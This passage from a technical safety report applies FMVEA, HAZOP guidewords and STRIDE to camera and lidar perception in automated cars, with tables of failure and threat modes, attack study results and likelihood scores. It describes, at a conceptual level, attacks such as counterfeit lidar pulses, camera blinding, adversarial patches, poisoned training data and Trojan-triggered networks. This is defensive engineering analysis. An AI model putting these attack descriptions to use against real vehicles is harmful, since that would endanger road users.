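Ceccarelli and Secci also ran 2,700 simulated drives with a driving program that relied on a camera. Some drives succeeded even with a completely black image, because the road was straight and nothing was in the way. These successes are a good reason to keep FMVEA's system status column.

A neural network is harder to divide. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried this for an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They adapted HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies prompt words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of a system. HAZOP teams usually divide a system by the function of each part, but this does not transfer easily to machine learning, so Qi and colleagues work on three levels: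 the complete system, the steps by which people develop the network (such as collecting and labelling data), and the stages inside the network. They call a problem on the two lower levels a latent hazard because it can cause harm only through the complete system.

In an FMVEA, labelling mistakes fit better under causes than under components, because the car does not label data on the road. The network's individual layers are also unsuitable as components, because nobody can specify which numbers a given layer should produce for a stopped vehicle, or tell from those numbers that the layer has failed.

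A workable rule is to end a component where engineers can record its output and compare it with a correct answer. They can then separate the camera detector's network from its post-processing, which applies the score threshold and removes duplicate boxes. If a stopped vehicle's score falls below the threshold, a single row for the detector would read "misses vehicle". With separate rows for the network and post-processing, the team can see that more training might raise the score, and that a lower threshold would keep the vehicle in the output but also produce more false reports.

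Dividing the system more finely makes the table longer. Seven components with six failure modes each need 42 rows, and splitting every component into three raises this to 126. Finer division also spreads small errors over more rows, so the team still needs a coarse row to connect them to, such as "stopped vehicle missing from the world model".

### Guidewords for failure modes

Such a coarse row describes what Molloy and McDermid call a hazardous internal system state, in which the system's model of its surroundings, or of its own condition, differs significantly from reality. The definition requires a significant difference because every model is approximate and slightly out of date. The state is hazardous because the planner has no other source to check the model against, so even a faultless planner can make a dangerous decision.

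To find these states, they start with three simple prompts for the whole vehicle: omission (a function is absent when needed), commission (it operates when it should not) and incorrect operation. For perception they adapt the longer list of HAZOP guidewords. Applied to the example car, the most useful ones give:

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object | Stopped vehicle not reported |
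| As well as | Reports an object that is not there | Vehicle reported in an empty lane |
| Other than | Wrong class | Stopped lorry reported as a road sign |
| Reverse | Value has the wrong sign | Vehicle ahead reported as approaching when it is moving away |
| Late | Too late for safe behaviour | Stopped vehicle first reported at 30 metres |
| Intermittent | Object or class comes and goes | Stopped vehicle reported in every other frame |

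They added "intermittent" to the list themselves, and the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why it belongs there. The test car's software reclassified the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, several times and discarded her previous path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is also an example of "late". A less serious example, of "other than", is a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

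The full list has ten guidewords, which overlap a good deal, since "no", "less" and "part of" can all describe a missed object. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the overlap and think experience may shorten the list. Some repetition seems acceptable because the guidewords also prompt analysts to consider flickering detections.

Guidewords do not prevent mistakes in filling in the rows. In Molloy and McDermid's table for automatic emergency braking, overestimating the distance leads to braking too early, and underestimating it leads to braking too late. These consequences appear to be reversed. A car that estimates a vehicle is 60 metres away when it is 40 metres away will brake late, and their table for cruise control gets this right. Checking each row with an example true value and reported value would catch such errors.

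The description of a failure mode should also include its duration. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest dangerous duration in *The missing link* for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour and relies on a lidar detector running at ten frames a second. The car's tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses. The researchers found through physical modelling and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a collision. Missing the vehicle in one frame is a different failure mode from missing it in 14, and is not dangerous in this scenario.

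*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same two figures, nine and five, for a camera-based detector. This is reasonable if the tracker, speed and frame rate stay the same, because the figures do not depend on the detector. The example car travels at 90 kilometres an hour, so it would need its own calculation.

Long runs of misses are rare if each miss is independent of the last. In tests by Salay and colleagues, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of uncrowded frames. They raised this to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error, which gives about a 1 in 87,000 chance of at least 14 misses during an approach of 55 frames. But they point out that misses are not independent when the car ahead reflects laser light poorly, because its surface is the same in every frame. The row for a dark vehicle therefore needs a separate estimate from the row for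 scattered misses in rain.

### The scene as an input

Cases like the dark vehicle could be covered by giving other road users, signs and lane markings their own rows in the table. However, FMVEA derives its components from the functions of the system, and these objects are outside the system the carmaker builds. A car may also meet an unlimited number of objects, and it seems odd to classify a parked van's black colour as a failure of the van. Without rows for the scene, though, the table includes a black van only if someone thinks of it as a cause.

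In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues avoid the problem by listing properties instead of objects. Their HAZOP models light sources and objects as "locations", just like the lidar's emitter and receiver. They combine guidewords with parameters such as reflectance, transparency and texture. "No reflectance" describes a very dark object that returns no laser light and shows the camera neither texture nor shading. "More transparency" describes a glass surface that the camera cannot see, while the lidar measures whatever is behind it. Seven of the paper's nine sample entries concern the scene, and the other two concern the lidar itself.

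Five experts produced 136 lidar entries, each linked to an entry in an existing list of hazards for stereo cameras. Not every linked pair describes a way for both sensors to fail together. For example, a retroreflector can appear in lidar data surrounded by false copies of itself, but the corresponding camera entry is "not applicable".

Their check of real driving data is more informative about shared failures. They used image classifiers to search about 41,000 frames of A2D2, a public dataset from Audi, for problems in the camera image. They then inspected the lidar data for the 3,455 frames that the classifiers had selected. Without the 48 false alarms, the counts are:

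| Problem in the camera image | Frames | Lidar also degraded | Lidar strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 228 (8%) | 4 |
| Particles, such as spray or fog | 623 | 426 (68%) | 181 |
| Underexposure | 94 | 52 (55%) | 14 |

A lidar is thus a good safeguard against a bright sky but a poor one against spray from a wet motorway, because spray is a common cause, a single event that affects both sensors. The percentages apply only to frames where the camera already had a problem, and all the scenes were in daylight. The number for underexposure is also uncertain, because most of those frames showed moving dark cars, for which it was hard to tell what caused the condition of the lidar data.

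Zendel and colleagues also tested several materials in a laboratory, with a lidar about 2.5 metres away. An empty acrylic stand returned only 5 per cent of the normal point density. Very black paint returned the full density, though the measured surface was about two centimetres out of place. The paint might still make an object invisible at 60 metres, where much less light comes back, so a row for a dark surface should include the range.

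For the example car, it makes sense to give an input its own row if the car relies on it, and to word the row as a property of that input, such as "rear of the vehicle ahead reflects too little laser light" or "lane markings are ambiguous". The effect in that row is a failure mode of the sensor or detector, so the chain of cause and effect starts one step earlier than usual. Any remedy has to go in the rows for the car's own components, since the carmaker has no control over other people's vehicles.

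### Failure modes and finished rows

With guidewords and the connection matrix, the team can now list failure modes for each component:

| Component | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Camera | No image; altered image; late image; the same image repeated |
| Lidar | Missing points; points where there is no surface; wrong distances; successive sweeps out of alignment |
| Camera detector | Misses an object; reports one that is not there; wrong class; misplaced box; intermittent detection |
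| Lidar detector | As for the camera detector, and wrong distance or orientation |
| Fusion | Fails to match two boxes of one object; merges boxes of different objects; drops an object that only one detector reports |
| Tracker | Confirms an object late; deletes it too early; keeps one that has gone; wrong speed |
| Planner | Ignores a tracked object; misjudges the braking distance |

Some of these failure modes are opposites, and a measure against one can make the other more frequent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a lidar detector that uses several separately trained networks to estimate how uncertain each detection is. Rejecting uncertain detections helps keep the car from braking or steering for an object that does not exist. However, if the detector rejects a real vehicle, a correct detection becomes a miss, so the team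 has to revise the rows for both failure modes.

Six finished rows might look like this, without the ratings:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | System status | Local effect | Vehicle-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour fringes in the image | Image processor skips a correction | Daylight, stopped vehicle 100 m ahead | Image looks usable but misleads the detector | Late braking unless the lidar path is enough |
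| Lidar | Missing points | Spray from a lorry | Wet motorway | Gap in the point cloud | Late braking, especially if spray also covers the camera's view |
| Camera detector | Misses the vehicle for two seconds | Unusual trailer, rare in the training data | Stopped vehicle 80 m ahead | No box | Late braking if fusion requires both sensors |
| Lidar detector | Reports a vehicle that is not there | False copies of a retroreflective sign | Empty lane, traffic behind | False box | Needless braking, possible rear-end collision |
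| Fusion | Fails to match two boxes | Camera has shifted in its mount | Stopped vehicle 80 m ahead | Two weak objects instead of one | Late braking if the rule removes both |
| Tracker | Reports the vehicle as moving | Box position jumps between frames | Stopped vehicle 60 m ahead | Wrong speed | Car follows instead of stopping |

The last row comes from Salay and colleagues, who note that a car may stop braking because it fails to detect the vehicle, places it outside the car's path, or classifies it as moving. A team that lists only missed detections would overlook the other two causes.

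Four of the six vehicle-level effects contain a condition ("if" or "unless"), because the outcome depends on the rest of the pipeline.

### End-to-end driving models

Dividing a system this way assumes that the car's software has parts whose outputs people can read. In an end-to-end driving model, perception and planning are trained together, and the parts exchange latent features, which are lists of numbers without an agreed meaning. Transfuser, for example, combines camera and lidar data into 512 such numbers and predicts the car's path from them, so an analyst can't write separate rows in the FMVEA table for camera and lidar detections. Interfuser is a little easier to divide because it also produces a map of nearby objects, which a safety controller uses to limit the car's actions.

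*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested both models in closed loop, so each driving decision changed what the car saw next. The cars drove a 1,130-metre route in dense simulated traffic, and the simulation ran at 20 time steps a second. The three attacks affected only the cameras. The first blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added ghost objects to the image data, and the third imitated the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference produces. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation (for example, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle).

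| Camera attack | Time steps attacked | Transfuser score | Interfuser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur | Every one | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, smaller change | Every one | 23.4 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, smaller change | Every 4th | 1.13 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, smaller change | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
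| Interference, medium | Every one | 69.89 | 100 |
| Interference, medium | Every 4th | 100 | 42 |
| Interference, medium | Every 11th | 21.6 | 70 |

Under continuous camera blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. Its lidar worked normally throughout. Listing lidar as a safeguard against a blurred camera in this car's table would therefore be a natural mistake. A broken lens mechanism can also blur every image, so the result matters for failures as well as attacks.

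The smaller differences are much less reliable. Transfuser's score of 36 is exactly what two collisions give (100 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the other scores also look like the results of single runs. Sahu and colleagues note that the simulation has some randomness and that a slight change in one action can alter everything that follows. This probably explains why some heavier attacks did less harm than lighter ones. Interfuser scored better under some attacks than without any because, when it wasn't attacked, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

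For a model like Transfuser, the analyst can separate the system only into the sensors, the network as one large component, and the controller that follows the network's planned path. The analyst has to identify the network's failure modes mainly through driving tests. The camera's output is still a usable boundary between components. Sahu and colleagues placed a monitor there that compares images across three cameras and two successive moments. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of three attacks, but they had trained it on those same attacks.

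## Attaching threat modes to perception components

The failure modes listed so far cover faults and difficult conditions. To add attacks, the team goes through the example car's seven components again using STRIDE, the list of six threat categories that FMVEA uses as its initial threat modes. For each component, they ask whether each category applies and how an attacker would carry out that kind of attack.

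### Six questions for each component

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) pairs each category with the security property it violates. The last column below restates the categories as questions about perception.

| Category | What the attacker does | Property violated | Question for a perception component |
|---|---|---|---|
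| Spoofing | Poses as someone or something else | Authenticity | Can another source pass for this component, or for the source it listens to? |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | Can someone change its data, settings or program? |
| Repudiation | Denies an action | Non-repudiation | Can someone dispute or delete its records? |
| Information disclosure | Obtains restricted information | Confidentiality | What could someone learn from it? |
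| Denial of service | Makes a service unavailable | Availability | Can someone stop, blind or delay it? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that they should not have | Authorisation | Can someone control it who should only be able to read from it? |

Seven components and six categories give 42 questions. Some answers will be "does not apply", and it helps to record these with a reason, because an empty cell could also mean that nobody considered the question.

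Spoofing applies to the lidar because its receiver may accept false returns. *Autonomous Driving Security*, a STRIDE analysis of automated driving by Hoque and Hasan, describes attackers who send counterfeit pulses while the lidar is waiting for a reflection. If the lidar accepts a pulse that arrives 0.1 microseconds before the real reflection, the surface appears 15 metres closer than it is. Denial of service applies because a strong light of the right wavelength saturates the receiver. Tampering applies to the packets that carry the measurements to the computer. One common lidar model needs about 175 packets for a complete sweep, according to *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

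The other categories matter less for the lidar. Information disclosure can reveal its beam layout, which helps an attacker aim a later attack. Elevation of privilege would apply if a workshop tool that should only read the lidar's status could also rewrite its software. Repudiation applies only if the lidar keeps records.

A selection of rows for the whole car might look like this:

| Component | Category | Threat mode | Vulnerability | Local effect |
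|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Spoofing | Foreign pulses pass for reflections | Receiver cannot tell whose light it receives | Points where there is no surface; wrong distances |
| Lidar | Denial of service | Bright light saturates the receiver | Receiver is open to outside light | Missing points |
| Lidar | Tampering | Someone falsifies the measurements | Unprotected link, or a hidden circuit in the sensor | Added, moved or missing points |
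| Camera | Spoofing | Another device poses as the camera | Computer does not check the camera's identity | False images |
| Camera | Denial of service | A laser or strong lamp blinds the camera | Bright light overexposes the image sensor | Altered image |
| Camera detector | Tampering | Someone replaces the network's file | Computer accepts unsigned files | Misses objects that the attacker has chosen |
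| Camera detector | Information disclosure | Someone copies the network | Workshop tools can read the file | None at first |
| Camera detector | Denial of service | Flickering lights slow the detector | Computing time depends on the scene | Late boxes |
| Lidar detector | Tampering | Someone replaces the network's file | As for the camera detector | As for the camera detector |
| Fusion | Elevation of privilege | A program that should only read the object list also writes to it | Permissions are too wide | Objects appear or disappear |
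| Tracker | Spoofing | Another program sends object lists in the tracker's name | Planner does not check the sender | False objects reach the planner |
| Planner | Repudiation | Someone disputes or deletes the driving log | Log has no signature | None on the road |

The fusion row follows an example from Hoque and Hasan. In many automated cars, software modules exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, where a program may hold publishing rights it doesn't need. The repudiation row follows another of their examples, in which a car's user or manufacturer might claim after a crash that the log belongs to somebody else or to another vehicle.

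Most of the local effects match failure modes the team has already listed, such as missing points or an altered image. The copied network is different because it does no harm until someone uses it to prepare another attack. An attacker with a copy can test thousands of patterns on a computer and print only the best one.

However, an attacker doesn't always need a copy of the network. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) considers an attacker who designs camouflage on a substitute network and uses it against a car whose software they have never seen. Keeping the network secret would therefore make the attack harder but not justify deleting the rows that depend on it.

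### Attacks that fit STRIDE

Foreign laser pulses fit the spoofing category well. Schmittner and colleagues restrict spoofing to connected devices and to functions that involve communication. A lidar meets this condition in an unusual way, because it receives reflections of its own signal, and an attacker can imitate those reflections with laser pulses. The category also suggests authentication as a sensible countermeasure. Hoque and Hasan recommend physical challenge-response authentication for lidar and radar. For example, the sensor can vary its signal unpredictably and reject any reply that doesn't match.

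Blinding a camera is clearly a denial of service. The usual remedies for a loss of availability are a backup and a way to block the disturbance. The example car has a lidar as its backup. Hoque and Hasan also suggest a removable filter that blocks near-infrared light, although it would help only by day because the camera needs infrared light at night.

Tampering with the lidar's measurements also fits, but the two vulnerabilities in that row need different remedies. If an attacker changes packets on the link, a digital signature will expose the change. A signature doesn't help if somebody in the supply chain has built a hidden circuit (a hardware Trojan) into the sensor, because the sensor then signs the false data.

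Hallyburton and colleagues describe checks that need no signature. The number of points in a sweep must lie between known limits, and packets must arrive at regular intervals. Some lidars can report two returns for one pulse, and the second must be farther away than the first. These checks catch crude falsification, but an attacker who keeps within the limits will pass them, so it would be better to split the row in two.

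These attacks either disturb a signal that the sensor recognises as its own, overwhelm the sensor, or interfere with the car's electronics. STRIDE analysts are used to looking for interference with the electronics and can easily overlook the scene in front of the sensor. A worked example in the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 shows this. It covers a headlamp system that dims its lights when a camera detects oncoming vehicles. Marques and colleagues analyse two threat scenarios from the example: a spoofed signal that switches off the headlamps at night, and a denial of service that blocks information about oncoming cars, so the lights stay dimmed.

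Both scenarios involve messages inside the car and an attacker who gets in through Bluetooth. An attacker might also keep the headlights dimmed by pointing a suitable lamp at the camera, without touching the electronics. A team that examines only the messages would have no row for this attack in its FMVEA table.

### A printed patch

An adversarial patch, a printed sticker that hides the stopped vehicle from the camera detector, is harder to assign to a threat mode. The camera is genuine, its images reach the detector unchanged, and the network's file is the one the carmaker installed. The attacker has read no secret data, gained no access rights and deleted no records, and the system runs at its normal speed.

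None of STRIDE's six categories describes this attack. The result is a loss of integrity, because the planner relies on an output that an attacker has made wrong, but STRIDE links integrity to tampering, and nobody has changed any data.

The team can broaden an existing category or add a new one. The choice matters because people tend to look for countermeasures that suit the category.

| Threat mode | Reasoning | Countermeasures the team is likely to consider | Value against a patch |
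|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of the scene | The vehicle poses as an empty road | Authentication of the source | None, because a road scene has no identity to check |
| Tampering with sensor data | The image contains something that misleads the detector | Signatures, checksums, protected links | None, because the camera recorded the patch correctly |
| Scene manipulation (a new mode) | Someone arranges what the sensors see so that a component working as built gives a wrong output | Training and testing with patches, comparison with the lidar, checks across successive frames | Partial |

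*SecMLOps* (2026) applies STRIDE to a pedestrian detector and treats adversarial examples as spoofing of the outside source that supplies the images. For authentication, it proposes that users log in with a password, a security token and a biometric check, which would not stop an adversarial patch. The analysis also includes adversarial training, in which engineers add misleading images to the training set with their correct labels, but lists it under integrity. Adversarial training came up because a data scientist in the discussion demonstrated that a standard attack worked on the detector. The spoofing category therefore contributed little to finding the useful countermeasure.

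Calling the patch tampering is more common, and it has the advantage of naming the right property. Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, list 42 threats to automated vehicles. Three of their tampering rows show how little the category settles:

| Tampering threat | Example | Recommended countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
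| Message content | Someone changes data on the car's internal network | A checksum signed with a secret key |
| The environment | Printed images mislead the sensors | Several sensors, so that the others reveal the error |
| Adversarial visual input | A pattern makes a stop sign look like a speed sign | Detection networks hardened against such patterns |

A printed patch fits both of the last two rows, so a team that used only one would get only half of the advice. Other entries in the list are harder to defend. For example, Wong Paz and colleagues classify conflicts between sensors as information disclosure. They also include ordinary snow, rain and fog under tampering while acknowledging that weather is not malicious, but natural snow belongs in a failure row in an FMVEA. They recommend authenticating GPS signals as a defense against fake objects that a smartphone puts in the camera's view,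 although the attack doesn't involve GPS.

Hoque and Hasan come closest to adding a new category. They put adversarial examples under tampering but list stickers on traffic signs separately as "physical attacks", because STRIDE assumes that an attacker's targets are physically protected. This explains well why the patch doesn't fit, since the back of someone else's van is unprotected. The heading is less useful because it also covers smashing a sensor. The car can detect that a smashed camera is out of service, but a camera that films a patch is working correctly.

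A separate threat mode called scene manipulation seems best for patches, misleading road markings and images projected onto the road. Its violated property would be entered as integrity so that security specialists can still relate the row to their own analyses. Foreign lidar pulses would stay under spoofing because authentication works against them.

STRIDE gives little detail about how attacks work, so Marques and colleagues link its categories to CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. An analyst who selects spoofing can then look up ways of doing it. The new mode has no such link because the team invented it, so they have to collect attack methods from research on perception. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) is a convenient place to start. It reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and identifies 20 attack methods. Most of the studies test attacks on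 a single type of sensor, so a list compiled from them will include few attacks against fusion.

### Starting from the network's weaknesses

Another way of finding threat modes is to begin with what neural networks do badly. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, do this for camera perception in cars that drive themselves under at least some conditions. They combine the car industry's two standard analyses, HARA for hazards and TARA for threats, and consider five limitations:

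| Limitation | What goes wrong | Threat scenario | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network fails on unfamiliar input | Someone puts an object of a kind it has never seen in front of the car | Integrity |
| Efficiency | It needs a lot of computing power | Flickering lights slow perception down | Integrity |
| Explainability | Nobody can trace how it reached a result | Someone causes errors that investigators cannot trace | Non-repudiation |
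| Plausibility | It accepts physically impossible results | Someone inserts objects with unrealistic shapes | Integrity |
| Robustness | Small changes in the input cause large errors | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Integrity |

The table leaves out some of their scenarios because they also distinguish three things to protect: the sensor data, the network's behaviour and the perception outputs. For example, a slow network threatens the integrity of its behaviour, while a delay in passing on its results threatens the availability of the outputs. This distinction seems too fine for an FMVEA. Flickering lights make the boxes late, so the example car's row lists the lights under denial of service.

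The unfamiliar object is worth adding to the example car's table because an attacker could leave a strangely shaped trailer in the lane without computing a pattern or knowing anything about neural networks. The camera detector needs separate rows for the unfamiliar object and the sticker because their remedies differ. For unfamiliar objects, Pavlitska and colleagues recommend more varied training data and a check that recognises unfamiliar input, whereas for the sticker they recommend adversarial training and greater robustness to physical changes.

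Robustness appears under all three protected assets. Pavlitska and colleagues assign a crafted object in the scene to the sensor data, poisoned training images to the network's behaviour, and the sticker to the perception outputs. Separating the poisoned images makes sense because the remedy is to monitor the training data. The reason for separating the crafted object from the sticker is much less clear. Both are misleading objects placed in front of a camera that records them correctly, and the recommended treatments are nearly the same, so an FMVEA team could reasonably merge them.

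They also say that the update and training pipeline needs protection, but leave it out because the five limitations do not directly affect it. Their list therefore has no scenario in which someone replaces the network's file. Leaving out the pipeline is also a little inconsistent, since poisoned images enter through it.

Their hazard and threat analyses both include adversarial inputs, which supports giving the same weakness both a failure row and a threat row. However, their analysis is based on their own judgement and covers only cameras, so it can't be used to check the lidar rows.

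### STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, connect FMEA and STRIDE more closely. In their method, STRIDE-AI, analysts consider everything that people produce or use in developing and running a machine-learning system, which they call its assets. These include the raw data, the labelled training data, the trained network and the network in use. The work has four steps:

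1. List the functions of each asset.
2. Note which functions of other assets they depend on.
3. Identify the defects that could impair a function, with their causes and effects. These are the failure modes.
4. Map the failure modes to security properties, and from there to STRIDE threats.

An FMVEA analyzes failure modes and threat modes side by side, whereas STRIDE-AI derives threats from failure modes by asking questions such as "How could the asset be abused or misused?" Deriving threats this way suits perception because the team can start from a failure mode they already have, such as "detector misses a vehicle", and ask who could cause it, instead of working out what tampering would mean for a detector.

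Mauri and Damiani also redefine the six security properties for machine learning. STRIDE originated at Microsoft, but Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* uses a separate taxonomy of machine-learning failures instead of redefining these properties. Mauri and Damiani say this taxonomy divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones.

Their new definitions fit vehicle perception less well. Authorisation, for example, means that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model and receive its outputs. An online prediction service can enforce this with a login, but a car cannot, because every pedestrian, parked van and advertisement presents inputs to its camera. Taken literally, the definition would class every ordinary poster, as well as a patch, as an elevation of privilege. Availability means that the model computes useful outputs that differ clearly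 from random noise. A detector that steadily reports an empty road could seem to meet that definition while missing the vehicle.

Their mapping has the same difficulty. It lists attacks that subtly change a model's input under raw data, where the threats are spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, but not tampering. It also lists evasion, the general term for misleading a finished model, under models in use, where all six threats apply. Entering all six in the patch row does not help an analyst choose a countermeasure.

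*STRIDE-AI*, an earlier version by Mauri and Damiani, applied the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. The system's live stream of sensor readings is closer to a camera feed, and the paper mapped it to spoofing, tampering and repudiation. These categories fit because the readings travel over a network, and an attacker would have to pose as a sender or alter the data on the way. In a car, the same three threats apply to the cable between the camera and the computer but not to the light that enters the lens.

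The solar example also shows that whether a signature helps depends on where an attacker gets in. A data logger at the power plant signs each reading, so nobody can insert false readings unnoticed, but the signature protects the data only between signing and checking. It doesn't cover the labels that the model learns from, which are added later on the company's own platform. Someone with access to the platform can swap the labels and leave every signature valid. A signature is also useless against a patch, because the attacker acts before the camera has recorded anything.

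### Three attacks behind one missed vehicle

STRIDE-AI's main benefit for FMVEA is that it separates attacks at different stages of a network's life. A patch, a poisoned training set and a replaced model file can all have the same local effect, which is that the camera detector reports no box for the stopped vehicle. An analyst who works from effects might put them in a single row, with "attack on the detector" as the cause. They need three rows because almost everything else about them differs:

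| | Patch on the vehicle | Poisoned training set | Replaced model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While cars are in use | Before or during training | After training |
| What the attacker needs | Access to the back of a vehicle | A way to add images or change labels | Write access to the car or the update server |
| What has changed | The scene | What the network has learned | The file that the car runs |
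| Cars at risk | Those that approach the patch | All cars with that network | All cars that load the file |
| Does a signature on the file help? | No | No, because the carmaker signs the poisoned network itself | Yes, if the attacker does not have the signing key |
| Main remedy | Adversarial training, comparison with other sensors | Check the data and retrain | Reinstall the genuine file |

Suppose the team lists a replaced model file, an adversarial patch and poisoned training data in one row, and the carmaker then introduces signed model files. Someone will probably record the countermeasure, lower the rating and consider the row dealt with. But signing stops only the replaced file, and the patch and the poisoned data are as dangerous as before. If each threat has its own row, the team lowers only the rating for the replaced file.

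The attacks also differ in their likelihood ratings, since placing a patch requires far less access than compromising an update server, and in the evidence they leave after a crash. If someone replaced the file, comparing it with the carmaker's copy will reveal the change. If the training data were poisoned, the two copies will be identical, and investigators have to search the training set. A patch doesn't change the software, but it may still be on the vehicle.

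Some attacks combine two of these. Hoque and Hasan describe a Trojan attack, in which an attacker retrains a network to behave normally until a certain trigger appears. In their example, the car makes a U-turn in the middle of the road when a particular sign comes into view. The attacker needs both the retrained network and the sign. The team could enter the retrained network as the vulnerability and "trigger in view" in the system status column. Without the status entry, the row would describe a network that always fails, and a tester who never showed it the trigger would find nothing wrong.

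A Trojan trigger on a sticker can look like an ordinary adversarial patch. To tell them apart, investigators could run the same images through a separately trained network that they trust. If only the suspect network fails, a Trojan becomes more likely. The test is not conclusive, because an ordinary patch may also fool one network but not another.

All three rows belong to the camera detector, even though the training set is not part of the car. This follows the earlier decision to treat labelling mistakes as causes. STRIDE-AI would give the training set its own entry, which helps the people who manage the data.

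### The component that owns a patch

The patch row is assigned to the detector because the weakness lies in the network, but this choice is not obvious. The attack comes from the road and reaches the network through the camera, so one analyst might enter it under the camera, as an attack on a sensor, and another under the scene, since that is what the attacker changed. If both do, the table will contain the same attack twice, with two ratings and perhaps two people responsible for it.

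The function matrix offers a way to decide. The row should go to the first component in the pipeline that fails to perform its function. The camera's function is to record light from the scene, and it records the patch faithfully. The camera detector's function is to find objects in images, and it doesn't find a vehicle that is in plain view. The patch row therefore belongs to the camera detector. The same rule settles most other physical attacks:

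| Attack | First component to fail | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch hides the vehicle | Camera detector | The image is correct, but the box is missing |
| Laser blinds the camera | Camera | It no longer records the scene |
| Foreign pulses create false points | Lidar | It reports surfaces that do not exist |
| Material on the vehicle absorbs laser light | Lidar | It does not measure a surface that is there |
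| Camouflage shifts the vehicle's box | Camera detector | The box is in the wrong place |

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, the attacker camouflages their own vehicle with a fixed pattern that shifts the position at which the victim's car detects it. The vehicle then appears to be cutting into the victim's lane, so the victim's car slows down. The row for this attack belongs under the detector, because that is where the attacker exploits a weakness. The error about movement first appears in the tracker or in the prediction that follows, but those steps process the false positions correctly, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about them. A better tracker might limit the damage, which the team can note as a safeguard.

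The row still has to include the road. Hoque and Hasan list entry points, such as road signs, separately from the attacker's targets. Khan and colleagues likewise record both the medium of an attack, such as a physical object or a false signal, and the module it targets. An FMVEA table needs an extra column for the entry point, which for the patch would be "road, through the camera". The column is useful when the design changes. For example, if the carmaker fits a camera with a different resolution, the network may receive a different image of the patch, so the team has to test the patch again even though the detector is the same. They can find the affected rows by searching the entry column for the camera.

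The table may also contain a row for the scene itself, such as "rear of the vehicle ahead carries a misleading pattern". That row can refer to the detector's row but should not have its own rating or countermeasure.

Some attacks exploit weaknesses in two components, so attaching the threat mode to only one is not enough. Khan and colleagues describe a common form of fusion in which the software projects the lidar's box onto the camera image and accepts a match if it overlaps the camera's box by more than a set amount. A false lidar box can lie well in front of or behind the real vehicle and still cover the same part of the image, so the software accepts the match even though the distance is wrong. The lidar fails first, because it reports points where there is no surface. Fusion also has a weakness, because it compares positions in the image but not distances. The lidar row needs a countermeasure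 against foreign pulses and the fusion row needs a stricter matching rule, so the team should keep both rows and enter the false lidar box as the cause in the fusion row.

Khan and colleagues cite work in which adversarial objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar simultaneously and evaded the checks between them. In the example car, such an object would need one row for the camera detector and one for the lidar detector, since each fails at its own function. The team should give the object the same identifier in both rows and should not list either detector as a safeguard for the other.

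## Rating severity and the likelihood of attack

The example car's table now has rows for faults, difficult conditions and attacks. To decide which rows to work on first, the team rates how bad each effect would be and how likely its cause is. For faults, FMEA has long-established scales for both ratings. An attack can have the same effect as a fault, so the same severity rating applies, but the likelihood of an attack depends on what somebody decides to do.

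### The 2014 attack-probability scale

Schmittner and colleagues rate the likelihood of an attack by adding four factors, each scored from 1 to 3:

| Factor | Describes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Threat agent | Target of opportunity | Mildly interested | Main target |
| Capabilities | Threat agent | Low | Medium | High |
| Reachability | System | No network | Private network | Public network |
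| Unusualness | System | Restricted | Commercially available | Standard |

Attack probability = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)

The first sum is called the threat properties and the second the system susceptibility. Each runs from 2 to 6, so the total runs from 4 to 12. The name "unusualness" is misleading, because the most ordinary components get the highest score. Rare systems score lower on the reasoning that attackers know less about them and need more effort to find their flaws.

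The total is a score, not a probability, and very different situations can have the same total. Of the 81 possible combinations of the four factors, 19 add up to 8. A determined, highly capable attacker facing a rare system with no network connection scores 8 (3 + 3 + 1 + 1), and so does an unskilled attacker with little motivation who finds a standard system on the internet (1 + 1 + 3 + 3). The table should therefore keep the four factors next to the total.

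### The patch, scored twice

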